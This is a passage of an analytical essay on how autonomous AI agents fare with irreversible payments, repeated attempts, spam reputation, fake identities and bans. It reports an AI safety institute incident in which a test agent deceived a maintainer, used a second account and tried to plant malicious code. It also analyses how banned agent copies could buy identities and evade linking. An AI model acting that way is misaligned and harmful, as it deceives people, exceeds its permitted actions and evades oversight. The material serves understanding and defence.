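Someone with 10% of the network's computing power who is six blocks behind has about a 1 in 530,000 chance of catching up. An agent that has sent money to the wrong address has almost none of that power, so its chance is practically zero. Solana, another large blockchain, relies on votes by operators who have deposited money, but a sender there can't take back a confirmed transfer either.

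The users of a blockchain can agree to change its record to undo a transfer, but they very rarely do. In 2016 most Ethereum users adopted new software that returned the money a thief had taken from an investment fund called The DAO. Users are unlikely to do the same for an agent that entered the wrong amount.

| | Card payment | Blockchain transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before it goes through | Fraud scores, card status, available money | Signature and available money |
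| After many failed attempts | Fees, then a block on the card | Small fees at most |
| After a successful mistake | Reversal, refund or dispute | The recipient has to agree to send it back |

An irreversible transfer helps an agent that is selling something, because the customer can't take the money back after the agent has spent it on servers. For the same reason, a customer may hesitate to pay an unknown agent in advance.

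One remedy is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the work is done. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks when agents buy and sell, describes one such system, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Two agents agree on terms, the system holds the payment, and a third agent judges the work. The system then pays the seller or refunds the buyer. This allows a payment to be cancelled before it reaches the seller instead of reversed afterwards, but both parties now depend on the judge. Many agents still pay each other without escrow. The survey cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments between agents on the same platform with no escrow or verification.

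Other systems build payment into the retry. Under x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase started, a website answers an agent's request with the web code for "payment required" and instructions for paying. The agent pays and sends the request again. An agent that responds to every refusal by paying and trying again could empty its wallet, even if every transfer is valid.

### When an issuer freezes the money

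Dollar-linked stablecoins are a partial exception. The transfer stays on the record, but the issuer can add a wallet's address to a blocklist in the token's program, which stops the holder of the key from moving those tokens.

A freeze is a poor substitute for a chargeback. It doesn't return the money to the sender by itself, and the issuer has to act before the recipient exchanges the stablecoins for something else. A sender who has made a mistake also has to persuade the issuer to act, and an issuer has more reason to help the police with a theft than to help a careless agent.

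The greater worry for an agent is that the issuer might freeze the agent's own wallet. If the agent started with $600 in one stablecoin and spent $15 a day, a freeze after ten days would leave it with $450 that it could see but not spend. Retrying payments from that wallet would not help. The agent could keep its savings in a currency without an issuer, such as ether, but then a 30% fall in the price would mean the original $600 lasted 28 days instead of 40. Splitting the money between stablecoins from two different issuers would limit the loss from a freeze without adding that price risk.

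### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

In February 2026 a software developer, Nik Pash, gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and tools for trading. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency, LOBSTAR, in its name. They gave the agent about 5% of the supply and arranged for trading fees to flow into its wallet. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR at a time and sending it to people on X who begged for money.

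SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* dates the wallet to 20 February. Two days later, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent all the LOBSTAR it had, 52.4 million, almost 1,500 times what it meant to send.

Estimates of the loss vary widely. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives the lowest, $250,000, while SolanaFloor puts it at $441,000 and Pash at about $450,000. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by the market price at some moment. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Selling 5% of a new token's supply at once drives its price down, so the agent probably couldn't have raised close to $450,000 either. Even $40,000 would pay for more than seven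 years of computing at $15 a day.

Accounts of the cause also differ. Whale Alert mentions observers who suspected a misplaced decimal point or an interface fault. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which the developer wrote under the name pashpashpash, gives a more detailed explanation that begins with a crash several hours earlier.

The agent's history included a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, which the model provider didn't allow. The harness sent that history with every request, so the provider rejected every request. When a history gets long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save anything important to a file, then summarises the history. But writing the summary also requires a call to the model, and that call failed for the same reason. The agent did nothing for more than six hours, until Pash checked on it and started a new session.

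The new session had the agent's files but not its old conversation. At Pash's suggestion, the agent read through its earlier messages and picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars. But it didn't learn that its wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR, because it had never written that down. When the next beggar appeared, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it.

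Pash's version is more convincing than the decimal theory because it explains why the agent sent its entire balance. A misplaced decimal point would produce that amount only by coincidence. Pash could also read the agent's logs. But Pash had a reason to tell a good story, since publicity led to more trading in LOBSTAR and more fees for the agent's wallet.

The agent could have prevented the loss by checking its balance before the purchase as well as after it, and Pash could have prevented it by capping each transfer at $500. Crypto users often send a small test payment first, but that wouldn't have helped because the address was correct. A card issuer would probably have declined a payment 1,500 times larger than usual, but Solana's software had no such check.

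The loss could not be reversed, but after the story spread and people traded the token, the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, according to Pash. Few agents could expect publicity to bring in money after a mistake.

### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

Lobstar Wilde was fully autonomous by some definitions. Mao and colleagues define an autonomous financial agent as a system that holds assets, plans and carries out its own transactions, interacts with outside systems, and does not need human approval for each payment. They rank these agents from level 0, where the agent only gives advice, to level 3, where humans set goals and limits and leave the rest to the agent. Pash told Lobstar Wilde to be itself and have fun, which would put it at or near level 3.

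Allen and colleagues would call this automation rather than autonomy, and the crash supports their distinction. For six hours the agent owned tens of thousands of dollars and a large stake in a cryptocurrency but couldn't spend any of it, because it couldn't get a reply from the model that made its decisions. Without Pash, it would have stopped for good, and if nobody else had the key, the money would have stayed in the wallet.

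A short script could remove some of that dependence on Pash by opening a new session after an hour of silence. But the new session led to the mistaken transfer, so an agent that can restart itself also needs a reliable record of what it owns and what it has already paid for, and it has to check that record before it sends anything.

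## People who give a stranger one chance

People remember a stranger's earlier attempts, warn each other about them, and let the first message affect how they read the second. A login page accepts the right password even after four wrong ones, but a landlord who has deleted four muddled emails from a stranger may not open the fifth, however good it is.

Suppose that a landlord expects 1 enquiry in 100 to be a scam. An agent writes to ask about a flat but gets the address wrong, a mistake that is 50 times as common in scams as in honest enquiries. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, the odds of a scam become

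$$\frac{1}{99}\times 50\approx\frac{1}{2}$$

That is a chance of about 34%, and the recipient will judge the agent's next email starting from that figure instead of from 1%. An apology won't help much, because a scammer would apologise too.

The agent has a better chance if it doesn't need that particular landlord. Suppose a first message has a 20% chance of getting a yes, and each failure halves the chance for the next message to the same person. An agent that never stops writing to one landlord has only a 35% chance of ever getting a yes. If it writes once to each of ten landlords, it has an 89% chance of at least one yes. Landlords can undo much of that advantage by warning each other. If each landlord who refuses has a 20% chance of alerting all the others, who then refuse as well, the 89% drops to 55%.

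### When one particular person has to agree

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that one of its test agents had been pressing a real person for consent. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

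In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything related to its task and found an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that getting harmful code into the project would help solve the task. Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project, but the agent needed the approval of the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

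Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the harmful code and posted a public warning. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The agent went through three versions of the code, replacing each one after someone objected. It also used a second account to support the change in the discussion.

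Demir began to doubt the warning after reading the replies, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's own Claude to help assess it, and found that the warning was right. The maintainer closed the request. In a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), Demir recalled thinking the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

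The defenders benefited from not starting afresh each time. Suppose that a reviewer catches 90% of harmful versions. If the agent can submit three versions and the reviewer judges each on its own, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.9^3\approx 27\%$$

If the reviewer refuses everything from that account after catching one harmful version, the chance that one gets through is only 10%. For a reviewer who catches half of harmful versions, the chance is 88% without that rule and 50% with it. The rule helps a great deal, but someone has to catch the first version. In several of these cases, AISI writes, "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

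AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It also misconfigured some tasks, which led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people, and nobody was watching the runs live. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

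It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that "GitHub is genuinely real", meaning the website that hosts the project. Yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

The figures of 17 and 2 don't reliably show which model is more likely to behave this way. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. But as The Hacker News points out, AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the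 accounts it left behind.

Experts disagree about the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The programmer Willison (2026), in the blog post *Incident Report*, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, is more worried, noting that agents built on several companies' models have taken unauthorised routes when those looked useful, even though the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

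Later tests fit Hobbhahn's point. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges Into Supply* (Gooding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also tried to plant malicious code using fake accounts, though this time in simulated open-source projects.

Mitchell and Willison give good reasons not to expect the same from an ordinary shopping agent. But the permissive settings affected only the agent. Demir and the maintainer didn't know about them and treated the account like any stranger's, so their reactions are decent evidence of how people respond to repeated attempts. A public warning was enough to stop the agent, but only because a bystander happened to read the code and then checked it again.

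### When anyone will do

Someone selling to many people can make money even if almost all of them refuse. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, to measure how often spam succeeds. They changed the links in some of Storm's emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy, and counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

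| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that Storm tried to send | 347.6 million | |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Sales | 28 | 1 in 376 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. At this rate, someone who sent a million emails would have about an 8% chance of selling anything. Free offers did better. Another Storm campaign invited people to open an electronic postcard that was really malware, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless program. About one email in 265,000 led someone to run it.

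The 28 pharmacy sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Other spammers were paying just under $80 per million emails, and at that price the campaign would have cost more than $25,000. The business behind the pharmacy probably took half of the income, so Kanich and colleagues calculate that sending would have had to be about 20 times cheaper to be worth buying. Because Storm kept advertising the pharmacy, the researchers infer that Storm's owners were probably running the campaign themselves and paying little beyond the wages of a few programmers. They estimate that the 28 sales came from only about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole network probably took in about $7,000 a day from pharmacy spam.

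The study by Kanich and colleagues complicates the price view. Storm's owners could absorb the cost of failed emails because they sent them from other people's computers. Someone who paid the market price to send the same emails would have lost about nine of every ten dollars spent. The researchers warn strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and email filters have changed greatly since 2008.

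An agent can write to fewer people than Storm did and choose them more carefully. Suppose it spends one cent researching and writing each message and earns $40 from each sale. It then breaks even at one sale per 4,000 messages, about 3,000 times Storm's rate. That may be achievable, since Kanich and colleagues cite an average response rate of 2.15%, or about 1 in 47, for advertisements sent by post, although many responses don't lead to a sale.

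*Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines scams that begin with an email and continue as a conversation. The scammer loses time on everyone who answers but never pays. An obviously ridiculous story about West African riches stops most people who wouldn't pay from answering, so those who do answer are more likely to pay.

The figures below are illustrative. Each victim pays $1,000, and each conversation takes $20 worth of the scammer's time.

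| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Victims | 10 | 8 |
| Income | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of conversations | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Result | $10,000 loss | $6,000 profit |

The absurd story loses the scammer two victims but avoids 900 conversations. If software could hold each conversation for 50 cents, the plausible story would make $9,500 and the absurd one $7,950. At that price, scammers would have no reason to use the absurd story, so scams run by AI agents may be harder to recognise than the ones people are used to.

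Herley also finds that if the share of people who would fall for a scam drops tenfold, the number a scammer can profitably find may drop a thousandfold. With fewer real victims, more of the promising-looking targets are worthless, so the scammer has to be choosier and misses most of the victims who remain. New scammers are in a particularly bad position because they have to find many victims before they can learn to recognise likely ones.

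An honest agent looking for customers has the same problem. If very few people want the service it sells, it may run out of money before it learns who they are.

### How complaints follow a sender

People who receive the same email rarely talk to one another, but their email providers share information about senders. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's computers against a widely used blocklist of addresses that had sent spam. Of the 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were already on it before the researchers saw them receive instructions, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half of receiving them. Once a computer was listed, most mail providers accepted less of its email. Storm could switch to other hijacked computers, but an honest agent may have only one address.

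Anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours permanently becomes a "bulk sender", according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google adds up all the mail from the same main domain, so ten copies of an agent that each send 500 messages from one domain would get it labeled a bulk sender on their first day.

Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages, those limits are 5 and 15 reports. Delivery gets worse above 0.1%, and worse still from 0.3%. A sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Since November 2025, Google has also been rejecting more of the messages that break its technical rules, some temporarily and some permanently.

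Google calculates the rate daily, so chance alone can push it up on a given day. If each recipient has a 0.2% chance of reporting a message, a sender of 5,000 messages a day will average ten reports a day but get 15 or more about one day in twelve.

These complaints can cost far more than sending the mail. Suppose an agent finds all its work by email and earns $60 a day. If 15 people report its messages and only half as many of its emails reach inboxes for the next week, its income falls to $30 a day, a loss of $210 over the week. At the 2008 spam price, sending 5,000 emails costs 40 cents. Google doesn't publish how far delivery falls after complaints, so the real loss could be smaller or larger.

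A high spam rate affects every kind of message a sender sends, so a customer who is happy with the agent's work might never see its invoice. Google's *Email sender guidelines* also warn that when several senders share a network address, the activity of any one of them affects the reputation of all. An agent using a cheap mail service could therefore start with a bad reputation because of what other senders did.

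An agent that emails fewer people avoids the bulk sender rules, but recipients can still report its messages as spam. Google Cloud tells developers whose applications send similar messages to many people that a spam report is "a strong signal" to treat the sender's future emails as spam. If an agent has only 200 possible customers, each report is a larger share of the messages it sends.

A mass sender can lose the main advantage of writing to many strangers, because even if each new person knows nothing about the earlier refusals, the mail provider does. This is an obstacle for an agent that wants to build a business under one name. It matters less to a criminal who uses each address for a few hours and expects to lose it.

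### When a project stops listening to strangers

Some recipients respond to a flood of bad messages by closing the channel to everyone. The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that between 30% and 70% of submissions were abuses of AI, a problem that hadn't existed two years earlier. He admitted that the rate was hard to assess.

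Many of the people sending these reports believed they had found something. The project tried banning them immediately, requiring them to declare any use of AI, and shaming them in public. In January 2026 it ended the payments.

The maintainers faced Herley's problem as recipients, because every false report took up their time. Suppose that checking a report takes two hours and a genuine flaw is worth 20 hours of work to the project. Reading reports is then worthwhile if at least one in ten is genuine. With 50 reports, ten of them genuine, the volunteers spend 100 hours to gain 200 hours' worth of fixes. If 100 worthless reports are added, only one in 15 is genuine, and the volunteers spend 300 hours for the same gain. They would be better off reading none of the reports, even though ten are genuine.

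Each worthless report harms its sender and also makes the project less willing to read the next one, whoever sends it. A careful agent with a real flaw to report could lose its chance because of failures by people and agents it has no connection with. In the model of bans, by contrast, a failed attempt harms only the agent that made it.

Stenberg describes curl's problem as "not really about AI, but the abuse", and the project works with Aisle Research and ZeroPath, which use AI tools to look for flaws. The maintainers know these partners and can hold them to a standard. An unattended agent may have equally good tools, but it starts as a stranger and will remain one unless people read its first reports.

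An agent can also make a refusal worse by how it reacts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the popular charting tool Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun. A post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" then appeared online. Sumsub's *Developer Warns AI Agent’s Defamation Post Shows Risks of Autonomous AI* (2026) covers Shambaugh's allegation that an autonomous agent wrote it. A person may have been more involved in the post than Shambaugh believes. Either way, the next maintainer who looks up MJ Rathbun before reviewing its code can find the attack on Shambaugh.

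## Whether a banned agent can start again as someone new

An agent with a record like MJ Rathbun's could drop the name and open another account. The barrier view and the price view differ mainly on whether that would work. A ban is a small fee if the agent can undo it for ten cents, and a terminal failure if the agent can't undo it at all. Which one it is depends mostly on what the new account is for and who has to vouch for its owner.

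### Why newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

Changing names online was easy long before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a press report about a woman who invented troubles to win sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders. When the members found out, she did the same in other support groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. A different hoax led a group for parents of premature babies to start checking that new members were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

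Friedman and Resnick study this with a simple game. Players meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done, but players can take a new name for free.

If players can't change names, they can punish a cheat in the next round, and everyone does best by cooperating. With free names, the cheat comes back as a newcomer. What happens then depends on how established players treat newcomers:

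| What the player does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates twice under one name | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheats, then returns to a group that trusts newcomers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheats, then returns to a group that makes newcomers pay dues | 2 | −1 | 1 |

"Paying dues" here means the newcomer cooperates while the established player cheats. If players rarely leave the game, established players need to cheat newcomers only about half the time, because the newcomer's average loss of 1 point cancels what a player gains by cheating and changing names.

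Honest newcomers also lose points, because other players can't tell them from returning cheats. Each time a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer scores 2 points less than under cooperation and the established player scores only 1 point more, so the group loses overall. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average player stays for ten rounds and scores about half a point less than the ten points that full trust would bring.

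Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than always distrusting newcomers. For example, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated would rarely help. If each of 10,000 players has a 0.1% chance of hitting the wrong key and cheating by accident, about ten will do so in an average round, so newcomers would almost never be trusted.

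Real dues take many forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and people trading cards for the game Magic expected a trader without a reputation to send their card first. For an agent that sells its work, dues could easily be the largest part of what a new identity costs. The freelance agent spends $40 a day on its model and earns $60. If a ban forces it to start under a new name and it earns only $30 a day for the first 30 days, it loses $10 a day and needs $300 in savings to get through them, even if the new account was free. With $200, it would run out of money and shut down on day 20.

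An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a point is worth one unit of money to a poor player and 100 units to a rich one. Cheating gains a point, so the fee has to be more than 100 units to deter the rich player, and a poor player who expects about ten points from the whole game won't pay that. A fee on new accounts could therefore keep out an honest agent with little money and let in a well-funded scammer.

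Paid badges may have this weakness. In *Renting credibility*, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) warn on behalf of the European consumer group BEUC that scammers exploit X's blue check mark, which no longer means what it did on Twitter. Meta's newer Facebook Verified badge is free, but in *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) argue that it gives users less than they should get, and they want the UK regulator, Ofcom, to set objective standards.

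Friedman and Resnick propose a free name that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one certificate per community, using cryptography that stops it from learning which certificate belongs to whom. A banned member can return only under an ordinary name, which everyone distrusts. This would protect privacy and make bans effective, but it would exclude an unattended agent, which has no legal identity to show the intermediary.

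Someone who can take one new name can often take hundreds at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a system without a central authority to vouch for its members can't prevent this except under unrealistic conditions. For example, a network might admit anyone whose computer can solve a puzzle that takes a basic laptop one minute. A participant with 50 times the laptop's computing power could then support 50 identities, and if the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, there is no upper limit. Websites therefore rely on outside authorities such as phone companies, card issuers and governments, and getting a new identity is about as hard as satisfying the authority in question.

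### What a verified account costs

Most large platforms rely on phone companies. A new user gives a phone number, receives a code by text message and types it in. A grey market sells these verifications in bulk, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) has followed its prices daily since July 2024. The researchers analysed the first year of data in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

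| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The average price also varies by platform. Worldwide, it was $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but $0.12 for Amazon, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.08 for Meta and Shopify.

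At these prices, a ban hardly matters to someone who just needs to have an account. The weak agent in the earlier cost formula needs 20 attempts and 4.8 identities to succeed once. At ten cents each, the identities add 48 cents to the $2 it spends on attempts.

Some purchased verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At a 21% success rate, a ten-cent verification costs about 48 cents per success. A failed registration can also lead a platform to ban the network address it came from, which may cost more than the verification did.

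Governments can influence these prices, as supporters of the policy view would expect. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But a rule in one country mainly affects buyers who need a number from that country. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see which country a number comes from, and prices for those apps rose by an average of 15% and 12% before national elections. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in a country with low prices can post about an election anywhere.

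The price of a phone number may also overstate what a seller pays per account, because one number can sometimes support several. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much this matters. If a number costs $K$ and supports up to $m$ accounts, and each account has other costs of $c$, the cost per account falls from $K+c$ to as little as

$$\frac{K}{m}+c$$

They apply this to Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. In those years, 58% of abusive accounts were on phone numbers that supported at least five accounts. A defender who assumed that every account needed its own verification would have overestimated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, depending on the price of a SIM card.

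Limiting the number of accounts per phone number can be a fairer defence than raising prices. With SIM cards at the high end of their price range, a limit of three accounts per number raises the cost of 60 fake accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 and adds nothing for a person who wants one account. Raising the price of a single verification code by a cent would charge that person a cent more without affecting the attacker, who buys SIM cards instead. Some platforms already set such limits. Researchers setting up test accounts for *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) could use a phone number for two Google accounts but only one Amazon account. By Maleki and colleagues' figures, a limit of two removes the attacker's saving when SIM cards are expensive and leaves a saving of a factor of about 1.9 when they are cheap.

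### What those prices leave out

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index measures the price of one text-message verification and how many are in stock. The buyer gets a new account with no followers or history, and the index doesn't show how long the account will last.

Accounts with a history cost far more than a ten-cent verification. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube accounts for sale on 11 websites between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, about 1,500 times the price of the verification. The average was above $1,600, so a small number of very expensive accounts must make up much of the total asking price. Beluri and colleagues explain that an existing audience makes a scammer look credible and saves them the work of building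 one.

*How much does a TikTok account cost?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined a single WhatsApp group where sellers advertised more than 2,000 TikTok accounts in five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235. These are asking prices, and some sellers may never find a buyer. Most sellers promised that the account was ready to earn money. Buying one is risky because TikTok forbids the trade and the buyer can hardly complain if the account disappears.

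A market in old accounts also weakens the argument that age can't be faked, because someone can buy a two-year-old wallet address from its owner.

How long an account lasts can matter more than its price. An agent that buys ten-cent accounts and loses each one after an hour would spend $2.40 a day to stay online. A $157 account that lasts a year costs 43 cents a day. The cheap account is the better buy for a ten-minute task, but an agent trying to build a business would lose its name and customers each time it lost an account.

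### Bank accounts and the law

Phone verification shows that someone has access to a number, while a bank has to establish who its customer is. Know-your-customer (KYC) laws vary, but most countries follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. A bank must collect identifying details, typically a name, address and date of birth, and check them against reliable independent evidence such as a passport or an official register. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who ultimately own or control it.

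After the account opens, the bank has to watch for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer, report suspicious ones to the authorities and keep its records for years. If it can't complete the required checks, it generally has to turn the customer away. It may do simpler checks where the risk is low, so some financial accounts are easier to open than others.

COTSI includes online banks and crypto exchanges, but its prices for them cover only the text message verification. A bank that texts a customer a code also wants to know who the customer is, so a low verification price doesn't mean that a bank account is cheap to open.

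An unattended agent has difficulty opening even its first account, because a person or company has to own the account and answer for what happens in it. If the weak agent from the cost formula needed a bank account for each identity, it would need almost five people for every success, and it could run out of willing helpers long before it ran out of money. In some countries, banks share records of customers who committed fraud, so each helper might then struggle to open another account in their own name.

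The barrier view is strongest for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Instead of buying a new identity for a few cents, a banned agent has to commit a crime against someone, such as identity theft, or get a favour from somebody with a lot to lose. The checks do sometimes fail, because criminals open accounts in stolen names and a customer rejected by one bank may find another that is less careful. An agent can also avoid the checks by using only crypto, as long as everyone it needs to pay accepts it.

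Social media platforms may come to check identity as banks do. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) proposes that governments require platforms to tie accounts with a wide reach to a legal identity, known privately to the platform, and leave small accounts pseudonymous. Under such a rule, a banned agent could still easily replace a small account, but it could not reach a wide audience under the new name without finding a person to vouch for it.

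### How one ban leads to others

A platform that bans one account has good reason to look for others with the same owner. It can compare phone numbers, payment cards, postal and network addresses, devices and behaviour. Some of these clues are much more informative than others. Suppose 1 in 100 new accounts belongs to a returning banned customer, and returning customers are 20 times as likely as others to share a network address with a banned account. Because families, offices and whole mobile networks share addresses, a new account with this match still has only a 17% chance of belonging to a returning customer. If the account also has the same payment card, and that match is 3,000 times as common among returning customers as among others, the chance rises above 99%.

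Links can also form chains. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a device with a third, a ban on the first can spread to the third even though those two share nothing. Honest people get banned this way when a relative borrows their laptop or card, and OpenAI may have made this kind of mistake when it accused the subscriber who denied having a second account.

If a platform responds to a ban by closing every account on the same phone number, sharing a number can cost more per surviving account than verifying each account separately. By Maleki and colleagues' figures for expensive SIM cards, five accounts cost about 45 cents if they share a number and 73 cents if each has its own verification. If each account has a 20% chance of attracting a ban within a month, four of the five separate accounts survive on average, at a cost of 18 cents per survivor. The five that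 share a number have a 33% chance of all surviving and otherwise all disappear, which works out at 27 cents per survivor. At a ban risk of 10%, the two options cost about the same per survivor.

Copies of one agent may be unusually easy to link. They have the same model, harness and instructions, and they tend to do the same things in the same way, whereas two people in the same office still write, shop and click differently.

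Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested how well a website can tell agents apart. They built a site with small tasks, such as answering a quiz question or waiting for a delayed pop-up, and recorded six agent systems, human visitors and ordinary web crawlers. A simple classifier identified every type correctly using technical details of the connection, timing, and mouse and keyboard behaviour. It did much worse after only three requests, and a live site has far more kinds of visitor than this test did.

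A classifier can also recognise the model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through the same harness on Wikipedia and Amazon and trained a classifier on their actions and timing alone. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 96% for the most recognisable model and above 70% for most of the others. Guessing would score about 7%. A classifier trained on one harness performed close to guessing on another, but training on both restored most of its accuracy. A site would therefore need examples of each combination of model and harness it wanted to recognise.

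Neither study identified an individual agent. If ten of the 10,000 visitors who reach a shop through the same popular assistant are copies of a banned agent, blocking everything that behaves like that assistant would turn away 999 honest customers for every copy. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, by an executive at the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs, states that legitimate and malicious agents look technically identical.

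That makes the other clues more important. The Arkose executive suggests looking for identical actions at the same moment, odd timing, and many attempts with few successes. Self-copying agents like those eggsyntax describes would also carry the same files setting out their character and aims, so they might approach the same customers with the same pitch. If a parent agent funds 100 copies from one crypto wallet, the blockchain publicly records 100 payments from it. An agent with an unusual harness and goal stands out more than one that uses a popular assistant to buy paper.

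### Whether a few survivors are enough

Someone who holds the price view can accept all this and reply that a population of copies can survive even if most of its members don't. If defenders have a 95% chance of finding each of 100 copies, independently of the others, the chance that at least one escapes is 99.4%. Any survivor can then make new copies, so the ban has only caused a delay.

The reply depends heavily on that independence, which is doubtful for copies. If a shared card, wallet or habit exposed the whole group at once 80% of the time, and defenders otherwise had to find the copies one by one, the chance that at least one copy escapes would fall from 99.4% to about 20%. The copies would be harder to link if they used different models, harnesses and sources of money, but the group would lose the savings from sharing, and some copies would have to run on worse models.

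A group also has to escape repeatedly to survive. If it has an 80% chance of leaving survivors each time defenders act against it, it has an 11% chance of lasting through ten rounds. Each round leaves the group small again, and a lineage that restarts from a single copy can easily die out by chance, as in the earlier example based on Qu and colleagues' replication condition.

The earlier comparison with an unfinished course of antibiotics applies only if the copies differ in ways they pass on. Even then, a group that regrows from one survivor inherits that survivor's habits, which gives defenders a new common trait to look for. The side that learns faster from each round probably benefits more, but nobody has measured which side that is for AI agents.

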